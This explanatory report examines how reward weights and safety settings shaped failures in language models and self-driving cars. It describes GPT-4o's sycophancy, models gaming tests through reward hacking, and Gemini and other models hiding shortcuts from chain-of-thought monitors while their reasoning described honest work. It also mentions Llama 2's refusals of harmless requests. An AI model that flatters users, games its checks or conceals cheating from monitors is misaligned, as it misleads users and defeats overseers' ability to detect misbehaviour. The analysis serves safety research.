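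Developers can also adopt the balance between safety and helpfulness in someone else's reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026) used an existing open reward model instead of collecting new human judgements, so any preference for caution in that reward model would carry over to the language model trained with it. *Rufus-Air* also lowered the scores of overlong answers, but only when those scores were positive.

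The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives safety's share of the training data instead of its weight in a score. Safety tasks make up a fixed 5% of the mixture used to train the model that teaches Beam safe behaviour. With that share held constant, reinforcement learning repeatedly made the model better at refusing harmful requests and worse at answering harmless ones, and a later training stage reversed both changes. The balance in the finished model therefore depended on the whole sequence of training stages, not just the 5% share.

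### Four safety weights for a therapy chatbot

Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, report one of the few sweeps of a safety weight for a language model. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to conduct cognitive behavioural therapy with simulated patients. Another language model judged each ten-turn conversation. It rated nine therapy skills from 0 to 6 and flagged up to four failures: giving medical advice, or failing to address a crisis, abuse or difficulty functioning in daily life. The reward was

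R = (sum of the nine ratings) / 6 − λ × (number of flags)

They tried four values of λ. The violation rate in the table is the share of conversations flagged, averaged over the four kinds of failure.

| Safety weight λ | Average skill (0 to 1) | Violation rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.16 | 0.38 | |
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.43 | More skilled, slightly less safe |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.13 | Kept |
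| 0.2 | not reported | not reported | Often unstable |
| 1.0 | not reported | not reported | Often unstable |

When trained without the penalty, the model more than tripled its skill score, but the share of conversations in which it failed to address a crisis rose from 60% to 70%. With the penalty at λ = 0.1, that share was 10%. Therapists who rated conversations without knowing which model produced them also found fewer violations after training with the penalty (0.20, down from 0.38 before training), though they did not rate the model trained without the penalty.

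The published formula's penalty is very small. Each flag subtracts 0.1 from the reward, while one extra rating point on a single skill adds 0.17. A rating one point higher for setting the session's agenda would therefore more than offset the penalty for ignoring a suicidal patient. The penalty may have worked anyway because addressing a crisis takes little away from the rest of the session. A small penalty was also enough in the self-play driving systems when avoiding harm meant giving up little.

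The code may also have used a stronger penalty than the formula suggests. Huang and colleagues report that weights of 0.2 and 1.0 often made the total reward negative early in training. Before training, the nine skill scores added up to about 1.4 and the average conversation had 1.5 flags, so a weight of 0.2 would subtract only 0.3 and leave the total well above zero. If the code averaged the nine skills instead of adding them, the skill part would be about 0.16, the total would be negative, and the same λ would count nine times as much relative to skill.

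A negative total should not by itself destabilise GRPO, because the algorithm compares each conversation with others in its group, and subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't affect the comparison. More likely, differences in the number of flags outweighed differences in skill. The judge's errors would have made this worse. In a check against human experts, the judge flagged 81% of the conversations in which the chatbot had mishandled a crisis, but also 44% of those in which it had not. At a λ of 0.1, a real failure therefore lowered the reward by an average of only 0.037 more than no failure. Raising λ increases the penalties for both real failures and false alarms.

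Huang and colleagues kept 0.1 because it preserved the gains in skill while keeping violations low. They did not report results for values between 0 and 0.1 or between 0.1 and 0.2, or for a schedule that raises the penalty gradually, which some robotics teams use. They estimate that their main training run cost about $700, so a finer sweep would have been affordable at this scale. A sweep on a leading laboratory's largest model would cost far more, although developers could run it on a smaller model first.

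### What the leading laboratories publish

OpenAI has published more than most developers about its formulas, but little about the numbers used in its products. Mu and colleagues released code and example data for fitting rule-based rewards, but their experiments used a simplified content policy that does not reflect a real one. Yuan and colleagues give the formula behind GPT-5's safety training, but do not say how severe a violation must be to score 0.2 rather than 0.5. OpenAI also discussed its reward signals after it withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, but did not publish how much weight each signal carried.

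Anthropic's disclosures are harder to turn into a formula. According to Yuan and colleagues, the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reports a preference for answers that both comply with policy and are more helpful, but this doesn't show how much helpfulness Anthropic would give up for a safer answer. No numerical safety weight is publicly known for a current flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Other methods may also have no fixed weight to publish. *Safe RLHF* (2023), for example, sets a limit on harmfulness.

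Readers would learn little from a published weight without also knowing the scale of each score, the share of safety prompts and the accuracy of the judge. TherapyGym's developers disclosed every number in their reward formula, but the effective penalty could still differ ninefold depending on whether the code adds or averages the skill scores.

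## Which language-model failures have been traced to reward choices?

Developers have traced two language-model faults to specific rewards or penalties and published supporting data. OpenAI found that a reward for a "nerdy" style encouraged its models to mention goblins. Google found that a misapplied penalty made a model less likely to mention its shortcuts. OpenAI also suspects that a new reward signal helped make GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, flatter its users in April 2025. The GPT-4o case is the only one of the three in which the balance between reward terms may have been at fault.

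The links between failures and reward choices differ in strength. A link is documented if the developer names the reward and publishes data connecting it to the behaviour. It is suspected if the developer names the reward as a likely cause but doesn't publish such data, and inferred if it is based on outsiders' reasoning or tests. Outsiders can observe what a commercial model does but usually can't see its reward, so they struggle to tell whether a failure came from a bad reward, bad training data or a badly worded system prompt (the standing instructions a developer puts before every conversation).

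It also matters what kind of mistake the developer made. Suppose the delivery robot keeps bumping into people:

- The weight is wrong if the penalty measures bumps correctly but is too small.
- The signal is wrong if the penalty counts complaints instead of bumps. Many people never complain, so a larger penalty would mostly teach the robot to avoid the kind of people who do.
- The application is wrong if the code also charges the penalty whenever the robot's log mentions a bump. The robot may then learn to leave bumps out of its log.

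An engineer can fix a wrong weight by changing a number. For the other two mistakes, a larger number can make things worse.

### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

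Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. One user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. The brief also lists more serious cases from a New York Times investigation, including that of a man who died after charging at police officers with a knife, but it doesn't show that the April update caused those cases.

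The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback and memory, and fresher data. The feedback change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The company believed the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

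An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, and two proposed changes each shift the comparison by 0.2 points towards flattery. Each change passes its own test because the frank answer still scores 0.1 points higher. When both are applied, the flattering answer scores 0.1 points higher, and training starts to push the model towards flattery even though nobody has changed the weight on the primary signal.

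OpenAI's account suggests that thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback was a flawed signal and may also have been given too much weight. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer at the time. A person who is told that their business plan is brilliant may click it even if the plan later fails. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, but also found it useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Given a low enough weight, the feedback might have improved the model without making it sycophantic.

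OpenAI could have tested whether the thumbs signal caused the flattery by retraining the model with the signal at several weights and measuring flattery each time, as TherapyGym did with its safety penalty. OpenAI reported no such experiment, so the link between the reward and the flattery is suspected but not documented.

Georgetown Law states that OpenAI "applied heavier weights on user satisfaction metrics", but this is an inference. OpenAI disclosed that it had added a signal and that the combined changes had weakened another. It didn't disclose how much weight either signal carried, or whether it had raised the weight on any existing measure of satisfaction.

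The system prompt and memory may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's brief quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects. OpenAI's change to the system prompt on Sunday reduced much of the harm before the old model returned. This shows that the prompt's wording could suppress the behaviour, but not that wording caused it. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

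Language models flattered users before this update. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 study by Anthropic in which models of human preferences often scored a well-written answer that endorsed a user's misconception above a more accurate one. A reward model fitted to human judgements can therefore encourage some flattery even without users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The April changes may explain why GPT-4o became more sycophantic, but they can't explain all of its sycophancy.

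### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI had four kinds of check in place before the release, and the flattering model got through all of them:

| Check | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Results generally looked good, and none of the release tests tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | They focused mainly on harm by malicious users |
| A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new model | Those users seemed to like it |
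| Hands-on trials by expert testers | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the model anyway |

OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the measures used in its A/B tests, and the new reward signal came from the same kind of feedback. If a model learns to earn more thumbs-up clicks by flattering people, a test that counts those clicks will record an improvement. Designers normally rely on a task metric to detect a faulty reward, but that works only if the metric doesn't have the same flaw.

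The expert testers gave a more independent judgement. Some worried about changes in the model's tone and style, although OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against favourable numbers and chose to rely on the numbers, which it later called "the wrong call". Sony's racing team, by contrast, had earlier changed GT Sophy's reward when test drivers complained about the agent's aggression, even though it was fast.

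OpenAI promised to change its testing. It said it would treat problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B tests look good. It would also test for sycophancy and, for some releases, run an early trial with volunteers. An earlier OpenAI statement, quoted in the Georgetown brief, had promised to refine "core training techniques", but according to Georgetown Law, the company had published no technical details of its fixes by July 2025. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether it had removed the thumbs signal or only reduced its weight.

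OpenAI has since developed a test, described in its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), that should be better at finding faults nobody thought to look for. The company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last answer, has the new model write a replacement, and searches the new answers for bad behaviour. In a study of about 1.3 million conversations, the test's estimates of how often known problems would occur after release were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

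The method would have caught a fault in GPT-5.1 before the model's release. The model used a web-browsing tool to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which suggests that some reward favoured it, but its post does not identify a cause.

Replaying conversations still misses rare faults. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in 2025. Even if each had sent only one message a week, a fault at that rate would have occurred about 2,500 times a week.

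### The goblin habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the most complete public account of a reward that produced unintended behavior. It describes how the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The habit was harmless, but the investigation shows what it takes to trace a habit to a reward.

In November 2025, users complained that the newly released GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem alarming, but after a larger increase with GPT-5.4, the company looked at which conversations the words came from.

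ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins, on average, about 78 times as often as other responses. This alone didn't show that the reward was responsible, because the Nerdy system prompt included instructions to use playful language and acknowledge the world's strangeness, and those instructions could produce a few goblins on their own.

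OpenAI then compared answers the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

That percentage is a share of datasets, not answers, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the average size of the advantage. There must have been at least 21 datasets, because no smaller number gives 76.2%. If there were exactly 21 and the reward had no real bias, a result this favourable to goblins would occur by chance in about one in 75 audits. With more datasets, chance would be an even less likely explanation.

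#### How the habit spread

The training code applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI found that during training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if the Nerdy rate had tripled from 1% to 3%, a rate of 0.01% without the prompt would have risen to about 0.03%. The absolute increase without the prompt is much smaller, but most ChatGPT responses don't use the Nerdy personality.

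Later training could reinforce the habit. Developers often save a model's answers from reinforcement learning and train a later model to imitate them. If the reward has made the word "goblin" common in those answers, the later model learns to use it too, even if its own reward is neutral. OpenAI found many such examples in the training data for GPT-5.5, along with others that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

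OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent. Removing a faulty reward doesn't necessarily fix models that have already learned from outputs the reward shaped.

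OpenAI documents this link by naming the reward and giving figures at each step, but the evidence doesn't include a model retrained without the Nerdy reward and otherwise the same. Goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 once the Nerdy personality was gone, but that would also have happened if the personality's prompt alone had caused them. The strongest evidence is the comparison of scores on the same tasks, together with the rise in goblins during training.

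OpenAI wanted playful, nerdy answers, but the signal it used to reward nerdiness was wrong because it also favoured goblin metaphors. Giving that signal a lower weight would probably have slowed the model's habit of using them, but the reward would still have favoured them.

The effects of a safety reward could spread in a similar way. If developers rewarded a cautious tone only on medical questions, the model might also become more cautious about cooking. Something like this may have contributed to Llama 2's refusals of harmless requests, though Meta didn't test that explanation. Such a change would be harder to trace than the goblins, because anyone can search for the word "goblin", but measuring caution or flattery requires judging every answer. This may partly explain why OpenAI could document the cause of the goblins but only suspect the cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy.

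### Google's misapplied penalty

Many recent language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it for signs of cheating. For example, a model asked to fix a program might write that it will just make the test print "passed". Reading the reasoning is useful only if the model has no incentive to leave such remarks out, so some developers try to keep their rewards from depending on the reasoning.

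Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which this separation failed. A penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main findings:

- Features of the model's solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common during training.
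- Words associated with hacking became 61% less common.
- The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had actually increased. If the 26% rise in telltale features means 26% more hacks, then for every 1,000 hacks at the start of training the numbers changed as follows:

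| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| **All hacks** | **1,000** | **1,260** |

On this estimate, the number of hacks the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, while the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. The 61% fall is in hacking-related words, so the model may have kept mentioning many of its shortcuts in fewer or milder words.

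A larger penalty would not have solved the problem. Suppose a solution that passes the tests earns 1 point, and an honest attempt passes 40% of the time. The penalty for mentioning a shortcut is either 0.5 or 2 points, and the reward code can't detect a shortcut that the model doesn't mention:

| Behaviour | Expected reward, penalty of 0.5 | Expected reward, penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
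| Shortcut, mentioned | 0.5 | −1 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | 1 |

With the larger penalty, an honest attempt scores higher than a shortcut that the model mentions. But an unmentioned shortcut scores highest with either penalty, and the larger one takes away more points for mentioning a shortcut. A penalty on cheating may be sensible, but this one was misapplied because it also penalized the text that developers use to detect cheating.

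This link is also documented, and Google had a comparison run, which OpenAI lacked for the goblins. In that similar run, the reward was calculated without access to the reasoning, and the model's remarks about hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty reduced the remarks, but weaker evidence that it caused the 26% rise in signs of hacking, since reinforcement learning can increase cheating without any penalty on the reasoning.

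Google describes the run as small and not part of any production model, so this is a documented training fault that did not reach the public. The size of the effect could differ in a larger model, or in one that spent less of its training under the penalty.

### Anthropic's exposed reasoning

Anthropic made a similar mistake in training models it later used. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* summarises the company's disclosures. A technical error gave the reward code access to the written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

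A separate error had also exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning had been exposed as well, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to prevent this.

The errors are documented, but no published before-and-after measurement like Google's shows their effects. Reward code with access to the reasoning doesn't necessarily penalise anything in it. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, suspects that Claude models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do, but its best guess is that these incidents are not the main cause. It thinks a more important cause may be that Claude sometimes reasons in the answer itself, which the reward function has to score.

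A comment below the article quotes a statement, apparently from Anthropic, that the exposure was limited to tasks involving graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. If so, researchers could test whether the model's reasoning is less candid on those tasks than on programming tasks, which the error did not affect. The comparison would be imperfect because a habit learned on some tasks can spread to others, as happened with the goblins.

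Redwood Research argues that the larger error would have been easy to find, and suggests inspecting 100 random examples of the reward code's input. A sample of that size has a 99.98% chance of including at least one faulty episode if 8% of episodes are faulty, but only about a 1% chance if 0.01% are. A more thorough check is to alter only the reasoning in many episodes and see whether the reward changes, which would show that the reasoning affects the score.

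Redwood estimates that a reasonably reliable process for catching such faults would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up. It adds that Anthropic's safety case at the time did not depend much on trusting the written reasoning, so the company had less reason to make such a process a priority. The same mistake would be more serious for a developer that relied on reading the reasoning to catch dangerous behaviour.

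### What outsiders can infer

Outside researchers can sometimes narrow a problem down to a stage of training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested leading models for specification gaming, which means meeting the literal terms of a task in a way that defeats its purpose. The tests covered coding and other subjects, and included single questions and longer tasks in which the model used tools. Every leading model gamed some of the tests, Grok 4 most often and the Claude models least often.

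The study also found that training models to reason with reinforcement learning substantially increased the rate of gaming. Something about that stage seems to encourage it, but the cause could be the tasks, the automatic checks that decide whether an answer is correct, the reward terms, or their weights. If a model learns to cheat because the checks are easy to fool, adjusting a weight would not help much.

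The ranking of companies is even harder to interpret, because Claude's lower rate might come from better rewards, tasks with fewer loopholes, or separate training against cheating. Any link between a developer's reward and its model's score is therefore an inference.

Outsiders can get stronger evidence by training a model themselves. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* did this with openly available models and software. It repeated an earlier experiment in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to misbehave in unrelated tests. The new models consistently learned to cheat across a range of settings. Some also misbehaved badly on some of the other tests, but this wider effect was inconsistent.

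In the study's most surprising result, a model trained with a KL penalty still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. Something similar happened at Google, though the reward there included a misdirected penalty on cheating rather than a standard training term like the KL penalty.

One plausible explanation is that the earlier version of the model wrote honest-sounding reasoning, so discussing cheating moves the new version further from it and increases the KL penalty. The new version can reduce the penalty by keeping the old style of reasoning and changing only the program it submits.

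*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found more misbehaviour in the unrelated tests when training did not include the KL penalty. A developer who chose the penalty's weight using only those tests would therefore have kept the penalty and ended up with a model that cheated while its reasoning described honest work.

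## Have crashes on public roads been traced to a tuned safety setting?

Investigators and companies have linked several crashes to specific settings in self-driving software, but no known official finding names a reward weight. Uber's software rules restricted braking in a test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while following a rule for pulling over. In 2024 a Waymo car hit a utility pole that its software had given a low "damage score". The official accounts of these settings don't mention reinforcement learning. These are prominent US cases, not all filings, so a filing that names a reward weight may exist.

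Three kinds of setting can make a car more or less cautious:

- **A reward weight** acts during training. It shapes the policy, but the finished car doesn't need it in order to drive.
- **A planner's cost** acts while the car is driving. The software scores several possible paths, for instance by adding a cost for discomfort to a cost for passing close to an object, and picks the cheapest.
- **A threshold or rule** triggers or blocks an action when some condition holds, such as a danger lasting for a full second.

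Engineers can tune all three by trial and error. A badly chosen threshold can therefore be evidence of the dangers of hand-tuning, but it is only weak evidence about reward weights.

| Case | Setting at issue | What it traded off | Linked collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | One-second wait and limits on emergency braking | False alarms against late braking | Pedestrian killed |
| Tesla, 2022 | Rolling through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph | Not stated | None known |
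| Cruise, 2023 | Pulling over or staying put after a collision | Clearing the road against the danger of moving | Pedestrian dragged |
| Waymo, 2024 | Damage score for a pole | Not stated | Car damaged |
| Waymo, 2025 | Moving on to avoid blocking a school bus | Blocking traffic against passing a stopped bus | None known |
| Waymo, 2026 | Priority of construction zones | One freeway hazard against another | None reported |

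In each case the company designed the software, but the official accounts don't explain how anyone arrived at a particular value.

### Uber's one-second wait

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the most detailed account of any of these settings, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It reports that the Uber car was driving itself at about 45 mph through Tempe, Arizona, at night while a woman was walking her bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

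Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s², or for changing the braking force faster than 5 m/s³ (a limit on jerk). The software then followed these steps:

1. It held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this "action suppression". The human operator could take over during that second but got no alert.
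2. If the danger remained and braking within the limits could still prevent a collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed.
3. If braking within the limits could not prevent the collision, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It did not brake hard just to soften the impact.

In Tempe, the wait ended 0.2 seconds before impact. That was too late to avoid the collision, so the car sounded its alert and started a gradual slowdown. It hit the woman at 39 mph, and she died.

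Uber told the board that it had added the wait because it was worried about false alarms. Suppose a test car wrongly detects an emergency once every 100 miles and meets a real one once every 10,000 miles. Without a wait, 99% of its emergency stops would be unnecessary, and each could cause a crash from behind. Cruise later recalled its software for unexpected braking that could increase the risk of a rear-end collision, according to its 2024 filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. But at the Uber car's speed, it travelled about 19 metres during a one-second wait.

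Removing only the wait would probably have changed little, because the car still would not have braked hard for a crash it couldn't prevent. If Uber had dropped that rule too, the jerk limit would have mattered. At 5 m/s³, the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car had only 1.2 seconds. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds gives an impact speed of 31 to 35 mph with that limit, and about 23 mph with the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash.

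Better tracking would have helped much more. Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. From that point, the car could have stopped by braking at about 2.5 m/s², well within the original limits. The simulation included several changes, so we can't tell from it how much the wait contributed to the death.

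The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. She had looked down for nearly a third of the trip, including about five of the last six seconds. The board also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to guard against their growing complacency, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It listed the impaired pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as further factors.

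Uber had also removed other protections. A few months earlier it had gone from two operators per car to one, and it had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because the two radar systems might interfere with each other. The NTSB accepted that a short delay could be reasonable in an experimental system, but found that not braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk. The record therefore links the setting to the lack of hard braking but does not show how much the setting contributed to the death.

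The evidence for a second setting is weaker. Streetsblog (2018), citing The Information, reported that two anonymous sources at Uber said the company had "tuned" its emergency braking to be less sensitive to unidentified objects. The board's findings do not include this claim.

After the crash, Uber shortened the wait in stages, checking the effect each time, and then removed it. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so the result may not hold at 45 mph. Uber was adjusting a safety threshold by trial and error, but the board does not mention a reward function in its account of the braking system.

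### Tesla's rolling stop

Tesla deliberately let some cars roll through stop signs. Its recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), lists the conditions. The driver had to have enabled the feature, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph with good visibility. Every road into the intersection needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the software had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

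The 5.6 mph limit equals 2.5 metres per second, which suggests somebody picked a round number. Tesla didn't explain the choice or state what the feature was for. It may have wanted the cars to save time or to drive more like people, who often roll through stop signs.

Tesla released the feature in October 2020 and decided to disable it in January 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA. The recall covered 53,822 cars, and Tesla knew of no collisions, injuries or deaths. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "there were no safety issues" because the car continued only if the view was clear (Insurance Journal, 2022). But this rule depended on what the car detected, and a car can miss a cyclist. Tesla acknowledged in its filing that entering the junction without stopping could increase the risk of a collision.

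A much larger Tesla recall in 2023 covered 362,758 vehicles. Fortune (2023) lists failing to come to a complete stop among the regulator's examples, but that doesn't show that Tesla had restored the old rule. The rolling stop is the clearest case of a company choosing risky behaviour and stating the conditions for it, but it isn't a case of a crash traced to a setting. Tesla's filing also doesn't mention a reward or reinforcement learning.

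### Cruise's rule for pulling over

After a collision, a Cruise car either stayed where it was or pulled over out of traffic. Cruise explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) that the choice depended on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. A car that stays in place can block traffic or get hit from behind, but one that pulls over can injure someone near its wheels.

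On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard and steered right but still hit the pedestrian. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so after stopping, the car tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian forward.

The rule was reasonable for many side impacts, but the software had described this collision incorrectly. Keeping every car stopped after every collision would have prevented the dragging, but it would also have left more cars standing in traffic after minor bumps. Cruise instead updated the subsystem that detects collisions and chooses the response, and reported that the car would have remained stationary with the update. The filing covers 950 driverless systems and describes no learned reward.

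### Waymo's damage score and priorities

Of these filings, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) comes closest to a numerical value for harm. A Waymo car with no passengers was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo reported that this kind of crash could happen when the map showed no hard edge between the pole and the road, the perception system had assigned the pole a low damage score, the pole stood in the car's intended path, and nothing else nearby would have made the car steer away.

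Waymo didn't explain how it calculated the score, whether the software had learned it, or how the planner used it. If the planner multiplied the score by a collision penalty, raising that penalty would have been a poor fix. Suppose a plastic bag correctly scores 0.01 and the pole should score 1 but also gets 0.01. An engineer would have to raise the penalty a hundredfold to make the car avoid the pole properly, and the car would then treat plastic bags like poles. Waymo told The Robot Report that its update corrected the score. Waymo also added the missing road edges to its map.

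#### School buses

Waymo's school-bus recall involved two conflicting aims. The cars had to stay stopped for a bus with flashing red lights, but they also had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a car could stop correctly, then drive on while the lights were still flashing because its software classified it as blocking the bus.

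These features had caused no such trouble until August 2025, when Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted what others would do. With the new predictions, the software more often classified the car as blocking a bus. A change to one part of the system can therefore make an unchanged setting in another part unsafe.

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this fault. To fix it, the company changed the software so that it no longer put keeping out of others' way ahead of staying stopped. The filing doesn't specify whether that priority came from a penalty term, a fixed rule or something the system had learned.

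Waymo believed its software update made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November 2025, after Waymo said it had made the update. In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*.

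#### Closed lanes and floods

In 2026 Waymo again named a wrong priority as a possible cause of a fault. Its cars drove into freeway construction zones in 13 incidents in April and May, seven of them on a single day in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the cars may have failed to recognise the zones or may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Its update improved recognition, gave construction zones higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one.

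The problem returned. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. California called Waymo's driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. A new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo is still working on a permanent remedy.

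In another 2026 fault, a Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. This might look like a badly set threshold, since stopping suddenly on a fast road is also dangerous, but Waymo didn't cite that trade-off in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from places and weather where they might meet a flooded fast road, which reduces the risk without changing how much that risk counts in the car's driving decisions.

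Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that two federal agencies are investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January, so more findings may follow.

### Why a reward weight would be hard to find

US recall forms have fields for the defect, the safety risk, the cause, the remedy and a chronology, but no separate field for the software's objectives or how they were weighted against each other. Tesla listed all the conditions of its rolling stop in the cause field. Cruise and Waymo marked that field "NR", for not reported, in their 2023 and 2024 filings. Waymo left it blank in its school-bus, flood and construction-zone filings, although it explained some of the mechanism elsewhere on the forms. When NHTSA acknowledged the flood recall, it listed the affected component only as the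 autonomous driving system.

Crash reporting draws more attention to collisions than to risky choices that don't cause one. Under Standing General Order 2021-01, companies report certain crashes involving automated vehicles to NHTSA. Two such reports led the agency to investigate how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians. Media reports, however, prompted the school-bus investigation, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). A car that repeatedly takes a bad risk without hitting anyone may therefore go unnoticed until somebody films it.

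Investigators can request more information than the forms require. Uber gave the NTSB detailed driving data and a playback of what the sensors had detected, which let the board establish when the one-second wait began and ended. The regulator also asked Waymo for details about its school-bus update, according to CBT News.

A reward weight would be harder to trace even with that access. A driving log can record that a threshold blocked the brakes, but not that training deducted 50 points for a collision. Investigators would need the training code, and changing the weight there wouldn't change the finished car. To test whether the weight mattered, they would have to train new policies with different weights and run each one through the same situation several times to allow for chance. With a planner's cost or a braking threshold, they could change the number and rerun the simulation.

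### Should companies disclose what their cars optimise?

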